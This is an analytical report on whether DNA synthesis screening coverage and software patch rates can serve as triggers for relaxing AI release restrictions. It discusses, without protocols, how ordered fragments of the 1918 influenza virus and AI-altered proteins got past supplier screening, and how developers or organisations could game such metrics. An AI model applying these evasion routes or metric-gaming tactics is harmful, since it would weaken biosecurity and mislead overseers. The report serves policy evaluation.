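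Most of the public evidence is about pledges. In Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, a short web statement, the company "self-attests" to following the US government's rules. *Gene Synthesis Services*, a web page from another supplier, GENEWIZ, advertises a "screening-verified" member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main screening body. A customer can't tell from that phrase whether anybody ever placed a test order, though it sounds stronger than a pledge. Under the consortium's common protocol, members only "reserve the right to refuse" an order, according to a summary in the trade magazine GEN. Gammack thinks the system is useful but calls it "largely an honor system".

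### The 80% claim

The 80% figure dates from the consortium's launch in 2009, when five companies announced that they would apply a common protocol and that they represented "approximately 80 percent" of the world's gene synthesis capacity. One of them, now called ATUM, still hosts the press release, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The estimate was the companies' own, and it was a share of capacity, or how much DNA the world's suppliers could make. Later writers described it as a share of all DNA synthesis, or of the market, and applied it to the consortium after its membership had changed.

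The share is very different when measured by number of companies. IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, about a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States, so five companies would be about 2.5% of the total.

IFP's goal for 2030 is for more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers. It considers two decades of voluntary effort to have fallen short of the coverage needed. So a trigger that relaxed a restriction "when 80% of DNA synthesis is screened" could have fired in 2009 on the industry's figure, but would still not have fired by 2026 on IFP's definition. An AI developer that wanted the restriction relaxed sooner would only have to argue for the industry's denominator, without falsifying any data.

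Staff at Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder that pays for screening projects, wrote the strategy paper, so they have a stake too. They probably have an interest in describing the present state of screening as poor and the goal as reachable.

### The influenza orders

The MIT exercise measured how suppliers respond to orders. Kevin Esvelt, who led it, described it in July 2024 testimony to a US Senate committee, published as *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered DNA encoding fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. Thirty-six shipped the DNA, and together they sent enough to make the infectious virus three times over. The orders named an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, which suppliers might have been expected to notice when checking the customer.

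IGSC members did hardly better than non-members. Twelve of the 13 members in the sample shipped, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), a commentary on the test. That means 24 of the 25 non-members also shipped. Only one of the 38 companies detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, so at least one of the two that didn't ship can't count as a success for screening.

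With these figures it is possible to put a rough size on the gap. Take the consortium's 80% at face value as the coverage, and let members stop one such order in 13. The share of orders that screening stops is then

0.80 × 0.077 = 0.06, or 6%.

This estimate is crude because it combines a figure from 2009 with a test from 2023 and treats a company's share of capacity as the chance that a buyer would choose it. It also applies only to the kind of order the team placed. Even so, it is far from what a reader would guess from the 80% figure alone.

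The suppliers have a good defence because they broke no rule. Esvelt told the senators that everything his team and the companies did was legal. He also said the consortium had asked Congress for regulation. Its members don't want to sell harmful DNA to people without authorisation, he said, but no one tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Gammack, who works in the industry, also asks for regulation and adds that a supplier that skips screening may win the order.

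Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, the peer-reviewed account of the exercise, also blamed the law. (Shay Toner of MIT is not the Helen Toner who proposed the adaptation buffer.) US controls on dangerous pathogens cover complete sequences but not fragments, so in their view screening fails however accurate it is. A supplier could have followed the rules perfectly, scored 100% on any compliance audit, and still shipped the fragments. The test is therefore weaker evidence of careless suppliers than the headline suggests, and stronger evidence that a compliance figure can miss the danger completely.

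The team tested the suppliers' practices in October 2023, according to a summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. At that time, no funding or release decision depended on the share of companies that screened, so the test isn't evidence of a Goodhart effect.

A covert order measures how well screening works on one day against one kind of request. If the 38 companies had been a random sample, the true share of suppliers that would ship could plausibly be between about 82% and 99%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the result doesn't apply to other sequences, since a supplier that missed fragments of influenza might well catch a gene from smallpox. The peer-reviewed account, published in January 2026, also described practices that were by then more than two years old.

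Live tests can't measure deterrence. The results don't include would-be attackers who never place an order because they expect a call from the FBI, and the researchers had the FBI's permission, so they had no reason to fear it. The historical record helps little, because IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. That might mean that deterrence works or that hardly anyone has tried.

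### Testing the software by itself

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, tested an earlier step, the screening software, without ordering any DNA. They used AI to generate altered versions of known dangerous proteins and ran them through the programs that suppliers use. The study tested more than 75,000 variants on four commercial systems, as the German technology site heise online reported in *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, and thousands of the variants passed undetected.

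A group drawn from several organisations then wrote and deployed updated algorithms. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who co-wrote the study, reports on his web page *The Paraphrase Project* that the software could then flag proteins of concern even when AI tools had altered their sequences. The improvement seems real, but the people who measured it weren't entirely independent. Tessa Alexanian, another co-author, had spent years building an open-source screening tool. People with that experience can find and repair faults quickly, but an official deciding whether to relax a restriction would want somebody else to repeat the measurement.

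It is hard to estimate the danger from the number of missed variants. IFP notes that when researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had altered in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably keep their function. If the same holds for dangerous proteins, many of the variants that escaped detection wouldn't work, and the detection rate for all variants understates how well the software protects. It would be better to measure the detection rate for only the variants that still work, but researchers would have to make the variants to find out which ones do.

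Speed is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such a score in a trigger. The study covered AI design tools from about 2023, and Microsoft researchers wrote a first technical report on the problem in October of that year, two years before *Science* published the results. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a November 2026 update from Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian acknowledged that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

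A readiness score taken before a model's release measures how well screening works against attackers who don't yet have the model. If the model helps people get past screening, releasing it lowers the screening effectiveness that justified the release. An official could account for this by giving the testers the model before its release, if the developer agrees.

### Tests whose results stay private

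Other groups have tested suppliers since the MIT exercise. In 2024 and 2025, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research body, planned to send orders from customers with different attributes for sequences with different levels of risk. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* set out to examine the customer check, the sequence check and the follow-up. This distinguishes most of the meanings of "screening" that a single percentage combines.

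IFP's authors collaborated with EBRC on one unpublished study and reviewed evidence from two more, from 2023 and 2024, but the results are not public. They report that the studies confirmed that screening across the industry is inadequate to deter, deny or monitor determined actors. They also mention receiving a short fragment of the Ebola genome at their coworking space in 2025, with no questions asked. That was only one order, and for the studies, readers have to trust people whose employer funds screening work. Their conclusion agrees with the published MIT result, which makes it easier to believe, but they give no rate that could be used in a trigger for relaxing AI restrictions.

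The results are kept secret because publishing them would reveal specific weaknesses and help attackers choose which companies to try. This secrecy conflicts with Finke's second requirement for a relaxation condition, which was evidence that all parties trust. A government could show the results to a few cleared officials, but a developer or a foreign state would then have to take the officials' word for them.

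### When the attacker chooses the supplier

An average over suppliers describes the experience of a buyer who picks one at random. If 95% of suppliers screen, and each of them stops every dangerous order, the chance that ten orders to randomly chosen suppliers reach at least one that doesn't screen is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

An attacker who knows which supplier doesn't screen needs to place only one order. Raising the coverage metric from 50% to 95% would not stop him if that supplier still didn't screen. Gammack makes the same point when he warns that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

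IFP disputes the weakest-link view. It argues that attackers usually can't tell who screens, and that screening also deters people and leads police to those who try. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars did.

The comparison with LoJack has limits. A car thief needs a steady supply of cars, so a small risk on each theft adds up until the trade is no longer profitable, whereas somebody building a pathogen may need to succeed only once. In IFP's own model of DNA orders, patchy screening gives almost no protection. Protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50% or 60% and becomes meaningful at about 70% to 80%. LoJack worked at under 2% coverage, so something other than coverage evidently made it effective.

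IFP's model, which it built in 2025 with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, follows an attacker who may be deterred, may find a supplier that doesn't screen, may get past one that does, and may try again after a failure. A cut-down version shows what the result depends on. Let 80% of suppliers screen and let screening catch 90% of dangerous orders, which are roughly IFP's two targets for 2030. A random order then gets through with probability 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.28. If an attacker keeps trying until he either succeeds or is stopped for good, his chance of success is

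0.28 / (0.28 + 0.72 × q),

where q is the chance that a caught order ends the whole attempt, because the police find him or he gives up.

| Chance that a caught order ends the attempt | Success at 80% coverage | Success at 95% coverage | Success if he knows a supplier that doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 63% | 100% |
| 50% | 44% | 25% | 100% |
| 100% | 28% | 14.5% | 100% |

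At 80% coverage, raising q from 10% to 50% helps more than raising coverage to 95% with q left at 10%. But q depends on whether suppliers report what they catch and whether anyone investigates, and counts of screening companies measure neither. IFP and Gammack are both right under their own assumptions. They disagree about the last column, and therefore about how easily an attacker can find out which suppliers don't screen.

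In October 2023 an attacker would hardly have needed to know which DNA synthesis companies didn't screen orders, since nearly every company tested shipped. This information will matter more if screening improves, and some measures that make the screening metric easier to verify would also reveal it to attackers. IFP opposes public lists of companies that screen because anyone could use them to find the companies that don't. It prefers national mandates, under which an attacker has to assume that any supplier in the country may be screening.

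### Machines and suppliers outside the count

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so nobody places an order for the sequence. A metric that counts mail-order companies leaves these machines out. IFP's 80% target includes companies that sell them, which helps, but it still counts each manufacturer once, however many machines that company has sold. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes how a 2023 US executive order encouraged equipment makers to vet their customers, though this vetting happens once, at the sale, and the machine may run for years afterward.

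Few laboratories own a DNA synthesizer so far, though IFP expects synthesizers to spread and to make longer sequences. IFP says that its target requires securing the machines and that nobody works on this full-time. Monrad and colleagues repeated this five months later, in November 2026.

Screening coverage also depends on whether makers of short DNA strands are counted. According to IFP, there are up to five times as many of them as there are gene-length suppliers. Suppose that 160 of 200 gene-length suppliers screen, and that none of 1,000 separate short-strand makers do. Coverage is 80% for the first group and 13% for both combined. As people get better at assembling short strands into genes, counting both groups becomes more accurate, so the metric should fall even though no supplier has changed what it does. An AI company waiting for restrictions to be relaxed would probably not propose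 that revision.

### What the rules ask suppliers to prove

The US government's framework of April 2024 was the first rule to make substantial funding depend on screening. Researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its standards. *Manufacturers* (2024), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says suppliers could declare that they met the standards either in a statement on a public website or in one given to the customer and the funding agency.

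The framework is therefore the closest thing so far to a trial of what happens when a screening metric has consequences. IFP credits it with spreading screening in the United States and abroad. At least one German supplier started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But IFP also reports that later covert tests found companies that claimed to screen but didn't do it well enough. The models in the previous section predict this mixture of real work and empty claims. It is unclear whether the grant money widened the gap between claimed and actual screening, because nobody published results from the same test on the same companies before and after the framework. Some of the weak screeners may have been equally weak before grants depended on screening.

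The framework's first stage was due in April 2025 and its second in October 2026, when suppliers would have had to screen shorter sequences and check for dangerous functions as well as familiar names, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the White House science office to ask whether a new version existed (Ossoff, 2026). On 2 October 2026, eleven days before suppliers were to start screening for function, the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do it, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*. Any supplier that declared compliance that week would have done so before the meaning of the standard was settled.

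The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came on 5 November 2026. It requires people with federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers, which must check customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also run mock attacks on the software and the suppliers. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, welcomes this as a replacement for "a patchwork of self-attestation". Under the old framework, a supplier could make its declaration in a paragraph on its website. Under the new policy, funding recipients who commit violations can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

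The policy also requires new benchtop machines to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised. It doesn't cover the many machines already in use, which worry Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news article by Wang Fang based on reporting in *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy the old machines back but doesn't require them to. The share of suppliers that are certified could therefore reach 100% while every old machine is still running.

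The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who account for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that serves only these buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker would look for such a supplier.

Congress could close that gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. That summary doesn't mention a test that each provider must pass. NTI wants lawmakers to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to direct NIST to test screening software, including against AI-designed sequences. Both bills lapse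 when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A California bill, AB 1864, would set similar requirements in that state.

Some AI companies that might one day benefit from a trigger support mandatory screening. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, alongside the heads of American DNA manufacturers. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers, describes the letter. Asking for a mandate isn't gaming, because a mandate would make more suppliers screen. But the AI executives might feel differently about how hard the test should be if the release of their own models depended on the result. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture,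 in which an industry comes to steer its regulator, among the main challenges for American screening policy.

Other governments have not yet introduced a performance test. The British government's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary and requires neither a declaration nor a test, though IFP notes that ministers have since named mandatory screening a priority. The European Union's Biotech Act, a largely deregulatory package, makes screening one of its core security provisions. IFP mentions no performance test in Britain or the EU.

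The American test doesn't exist yet either. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and before then NIST has to write the standards, verify the software and organise the mock attacks, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom Wang quotes, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but isn't sure the money will come. Until it does, figures for the share of suppliers that screen will mostly be based on the suppliers' own declarations.

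## Operating records of software patching

Organisations keep far better records of software patching than of DNA screening. Software makers date their patches, management tools log which computers have installed them, and outsiders can test computers for many flaws over the internet. This should make the patch rate one of the easier readiness metrics to trust, but the rate still depends heavily on where the count starts and whether the list of computers is complete.

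### One flaw from discovery to installation

WolfSSL is an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. With a forged certificate, a fake banking site would have looked genuine to visitors.

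A finding like this begins as a candidate, the model's claim that a flaw exists. In most cases an outside security firm then tries to reproduce the flaw. If it is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report for the code's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers reply, write a fix and release it, at which point Anthropic counts the flaw as patched. WolfSSL's flaw has been through all these steps and is listed as CVE-2026-5194 in the public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

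A released fix, though, protects users only once it is installed. A company that sells routers containing wolfSSL has to build the new version into its own update, and the router's owner then has to install it. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) measured this last step for ten popular programs, using data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 8.4 million computers. By the time an exploit for a flaw appeared, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers typically had the patch. When two programs contained the same faulty code, their makers released fixes up to 118 days apart, so a user could patch one copy of the flaw and keep the other. Automatic updates have probably raised the 14% since then, but wolfSSL is also shared code, so its fixes can still reach some products later than others.

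A "patch rate" could therefore mean the share of candidate flaws, confirmed flaws or reported flaws that have a fix, or the share of vulnerable devices that have installed the fix. Only the device share comes close to measuring protection, and it is the hardest to collect.

### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

Anthropic publishes a count for most of these steps on a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 629 patched flaws. The share of flaws patched varies widely depending on which of the page's totals is used as the denominator.

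| Starting point | Number on 2 November 2026 | 629 patches as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 1.7% |
| Confirmed by outside firms | 6,009 | 10.5% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 12.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 17.3% |

The 10.5% and 17.3% are only rough ratios. Anthropic sends many findings straight to maintainers without an outside review, so the firms never reviewed some of the patched flaws. Anthropic also counts a patch even when the maintainers never answered the report.

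The 1.7%, the lowest figure in the table, may be the most relevant measure of how exposed the software is. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, and if that rate holds for the rest, most of the candidates are real flaws. An attacker who finds one independently doesn't have to wait for a reviewer to confirm it. The figure does seem unfair to the maintainers, since nobody has told them about most of the candidates.

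Anthropic overwrites its dashboard with each update, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the text of 22 May on a public mailing list. Coopersmith works for Oracle, a partner in Anthropic's project, but takes no part in the project himself. The dashboard then showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, which is 6% of those reported and 0.4% of the 23,019 candidates.

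The patch rate over reported flaws doubled in just over five months, from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. This change would have counted as progress under a trigger tied to the rate and as a setback under one tied to the backlog. The software was probably a little safer in November, because 532 more flaws had fixes and the unfixed ones had existed all along, but neither the rate nor the backlog measures how much safer.

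The rate may have risen partly because Anthropic removed entries from the list. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of flaws reported, were lower in November than in October because staff had found many duplicates and withdrawn some findings. If staff removed 500 unpatched duplicates, for example, the rate would have risen from 11.3% (629/5,587) to 12.4% with no new patches. Removing duplicates makes the count more accurate, and Anthropic disclosed the change, but an official comparing two readings of a trigger would need to know about it.

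Anthropic also changed how it counted public advisories. In May, it stated that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had an advisory or a CVE number. In November, it reported 733 identifiers, more than the number of patches, because it now included flaws without a fix and counted a flaw twice if it appeared in two registers.

### Why so few patches, and who can check

Anthropic's May report also covered severe flaws, those rated high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported to them, or 14%. The report gave three reasons for the low number. First, most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw is published. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to search for these fixes with its own model, so it probably misses some. Third, maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

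The November figures give a partial check on the first reason, because by then every flaw reported by 22 May was well past 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, only 39% of them would have had a fix. The true share must be lower, since some of the patches were for later reports, unless many of the May reports turned out to be duplicates. Most of these flaws therefore had no recorded fix even after 90 days. Unannounced fixes may account for some of the shortfall, but there is outside evidence of overload. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog of reports that forced programmes for receiving them to close, including the one run by cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

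On 8 June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". His main objection, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), was that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The three reasons partly address this, but they also come from Anthropic. Releasing the details while flaws are still open would help attackers, as would publishing the withheld tests of DNA suppliers.

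Anthropic's partial solution is a ledger of hashes, which held 7,349 entries on 2 November. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone who later gets the document can repeat the calculation and check whether the code matches, but nobody can recover the document from the code. Anthropic computes each hash from a record of the project's name, the flaw's location, the instructions for reproducing it and its severity ratings at the time. Once the waiting period for a flaw ends, outsiders can confirm that Anthropic didn't make up the finding afterwards or change its description.

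The published hashes answer the suspicion that Anthropic could be rewriting its findings, but most of Schneier's question remains. A hash proves that a text existed, but not that the flaw it describes is real. Outsiders can't use it to check how many patches exist for undisclosed flaws or whether those patches have been installed. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders only ever see the hash and a date.

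Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reviewed the ledger about three weeks after its launch. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 fixed entries, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Ten findings were overdue for publication. Several patches predated the reports they were supposed to answer, perhaps because someone else had found the same flaw first. Such a fix protects users just as well, but it isn't evidence that the reporting programme works. Anthropic's glossary now defines a patched flaw as one whose fix came after the report.

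When Anthropic published the May figures, it was withholding this class of model from general release because it lacked safeguards against misuse. The patch rate was therefore not a trigger for release.

### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

American civilian agencies patch under orders from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. To enter the catalogue, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive issued in November 2021, gave agencies two weeks to deal with each listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't patch a system in time had to take it off the network.

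The catalogue exists because attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so an agency that patches everything in order of discovery spends most of its effort on flaws nobody is attacking. For the same reason, the share of listed flaws that an agency fixes on time is a better readiness metric than its overall patch rate.

An agency with two weeks to patch could meet every deadline and still be open to attack for days while somebody was using the flaw. According to CISA's figures, attackers were using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. Because CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, there is already at least one victim when the two weeks begin.

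Agencies report their patching progress through the shared Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation dashboard, which is supposed to collect the data automatically. According to SecurityWeek, the 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed their deadlines, so they had only a modest incentive to overstate their progress.

Auditors nevertheless found weaknesses in the reports. An audit from before the directive, quoted by The Stack, found that CISA had no strategy for checking whether agencies had completed the actions they reported. Seven agencies later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that poor data quality forced them to correct figures by hand, while four others said the dashboard had helped automate their reporting. GAO also credited the monitoring programme with minimising exposure to known flaws at 22 of 23 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's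 *GAO Issues Report on CISA’s Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program*. An official who saw only that figure would have a much more favourable view than one who also knew about the corrections. The agencies' own inspectors general had earlier been more critical. When Senate staff reviewed their audits of eight agencies in 2019, most of the eight lacked an accurate inventory of their systems and installed patches late.

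CISA does its own checks by scanning agencies' systems from the internet. The scans miss any flaw that can be seen only from inside the network, and they require the agency's cooperation. The advisory firm IANS Research claims in *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans from, and notes that CISA has now ordered them to stop. Security staff often block unfamiliar scanners as a routine precaution, so the agencies weren't necessarily hiding anything, but the blocking reduced what CISA could verify.

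### New deadlines in 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a directive, BOD 26-04, to replace the one from 2021, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. The deadlines now depend on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain total or partial control. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four counts, and they must also look for signs of an earlier break-in, because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, 2026). The least dangerous flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

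CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Suppose a similar agency has 1,000 flaws and handles all but the ten most urgent as required, leaving those ten open. Its compliance rate is 99%, or 97.5% (390/400) if it counts only the 400 flaws with a fixed deadline. Either figure would satisfy a 95% trigger, even though the ten open flaws are the ones attackers are using to take over systems exposed to the internet.

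The new rules also make old and new compliance rates hard to compare. An agency that patches as it did before may now miss more of its urgent deadlines but fewer of the others, because many flaws can be patched later.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch within three days, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, thinks they can. The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, but CISA has already been setting very short ones for individual flaws. On a Tuesday in late October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

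According to the security company Tenable, CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions that determine an agency's deadline for patching each flaw, but the agency decides from its own inventory whether a system is exposed to the internet. A system wrongly marked as internal can get a later deadline. CISA requires agencies to confirm their internet addresses every quarter and to allow its scans, which should catch some of these errors.

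FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will also require private providers to follow matching rules by the same date in December. Their sales to government may then depend on how well they appear to patch. If their reported patching rates rise after December while outside scans find as many open flaws as before, that would be the most direct evidence so far of a Goodhart effect in patching. The existing federal record shows that figures can be wrong or incomplete, but not that attaching greater consequences to them made them less accurate or complete.

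### How quickly organisations fix listed flaws

The most widely quoted figures for organisations in general come from telecommunications company Verizon's yearly breach report. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

These figures don't depend on agencies' reports to CISA, but they come from security companies. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that his employer, Qualys, supplied more than a billion records of fixes. Tenable (2026) also contributed data. Both companies sell tools for finding and fixing flaws, so they benefit commercially when patching looks poor. But their customers already pay someone to look for flaws, and organisations that don't may well patch more slowly.

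The share of listed flaws that organisations fixed fell from 38% to 26%, while the number that the median organisation had to fix rose by about 50%, from 11 to about 16.5. Multiplying the two gives roughly 4.2 flaws fixed per organisation in the earlier year (0.38 × 11) and 4.3 in the later one (0.26 × 16.5). These figures are approximate because they combine an overall share with a median, but they suggest that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before and that the share fell because the list grew.

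AI is likely to make the list grow faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted the severe flaws that 21 large software organisations disclosed each month. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to better tools and perhaps part to more people looking. A readiness metric based on the patch rate could therefore fall because defenders have found more of the existing flaws, which is good in the long run. If an AI developer's model finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them, it would lower the metric that has to rise before release.

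### Equifax, 2017

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on about 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. They got in through a flaw that Equifax had ordered its staff to patch two months earlier. GAO and the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee reconstructed the events in separate 2018 reports.

On 7 March, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a fix for a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a server. Two days later, Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 people and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. The mailing list was out of date, and the message didn't reach those responsible for patching an online portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. The following week, the team scanned the company's systems for the flaw, but the scan missed the vulnerable software on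 the portal. Attackers entered through the portal in mid-May, and Equifax didn't notice them until the end of July.

It noticed them then because staff had replaced an expired certificate on a device that inspected network traffic. Until then the device had let encrypted traffic through uninspected, so a second defence was also installed but not working.

If asked for a compliance rate after its scan, Equifax would probably have reported an excellent one. The company had issued a patching order with a deadline much shorter than CISA's two weeks, and the scan had found no vulnerable systems. The rate could still have been wrong without anyone lying, because Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems, as Senate investigators later found. A vulnerable server missing from the inventory is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the rate can reach 100% while that server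 remains vulnerable.

### How the rate can rise while protection doesn't

Incomplete inventories are the best-documented cause. The Equifax breach shows how much damage one missed system can do, and audits of federal agencies suggest that such gaps were common. The gaps usually come from neglect, but a trigger tied to the score would give organizations less reason to look for forgotten machines, since every vulnerable one they found would lower it.

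The records also show changes in severity ratings. Of the findings that reviewers checked in Mythos Preview's first months, the model had rated 1,752 as high or critical. The reviewers agreed with that rating for 1,094 and judged another 493 to be real but less serious. Suppose maintainers had fixed 300 of the 1,094 and none of the 493. The new ratings alone would raise the patch rate for severe flaws from 19% (300/1,587) to 27% (300/1,094). These revisions were honest corrections by outside experts, but an organisation that rates its own flaws could downgrade them to improve its score. None of the evidence here shows an organisation doing so.

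Most patch rates count a trivial flaw the same as a dangerous one, so a team could raise its rate by fixing the easy flaws first. Anthropic's May figures suggest that open-source maintainers instead prioritized severe flaws. They had patched 14% of the severe flaws reported to them, but only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. However, these maintainers had no target to meet, and a manager with a quarterly quota might fix the easy flaws first.

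Exceptions can also make a patching rate look better than it is, if an organisation leaves out of the count whatever it has decided not to patch. CISA limits this in federal agencies by refusing to grant waivers. But its 2021 directive accepted isolation as a form of removal from the network, so an agency could comply by cutting a system off from the others instead of patching it. Isolation protects a system when it is done properly, but bad isolation would count the same unless somebody tested it. The published records do not show that this has happened.

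An organisation could even raise its patch rate by looking for fewer flaws. A project that stops accepting reports has fewer reported flaws to fix, so its patch rate may improve while the unreported flaws remain in the code. cURL closed its bug programme because it was overloaded, and nobody has suggested that it did so to improve its statistics. But if AI restrictions were relaxed once patch rates reached a set level, anyone who wanted them relaxed sooner would have a reason to close such a programme.

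### What no patching record contains

A patch rate can cover only known flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Most of the 271 had presumably been in the browser for some time, so a company that had installed every Firefox update would have had a perfect patch rate just before Firefox 150 came out, with a couple of hundred unknown flaws on each computer. Like a DNA screening score, a patch rate taken before a new AI model's release does not measure what attackers can do once they have the model.

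Patching doesn't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that CISA's 2026 directive concentrates on systems at the edge of a network because intruders often move around inside with stolen passwords or by exploiting poor settings. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that the guidance also doesn't address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them or flaws that have no patch.

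As with synthetic DNA, nobody can tell from the records whether the defences stopped any attacks or hardly anyone tried. Counts of successful attacks are also incomplete, because some victims never notice. When CISA issued its order about PHP in October, DiMolfetta reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. CISA now requires a search for earlier break-ins for the most urgent flaws, which could help by showing how often a patch that met the deadline still came too late. If CISA published the results, officials could compare them with the compliance rate.

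## Stockpiles and preparedness scores tested by real emergencies

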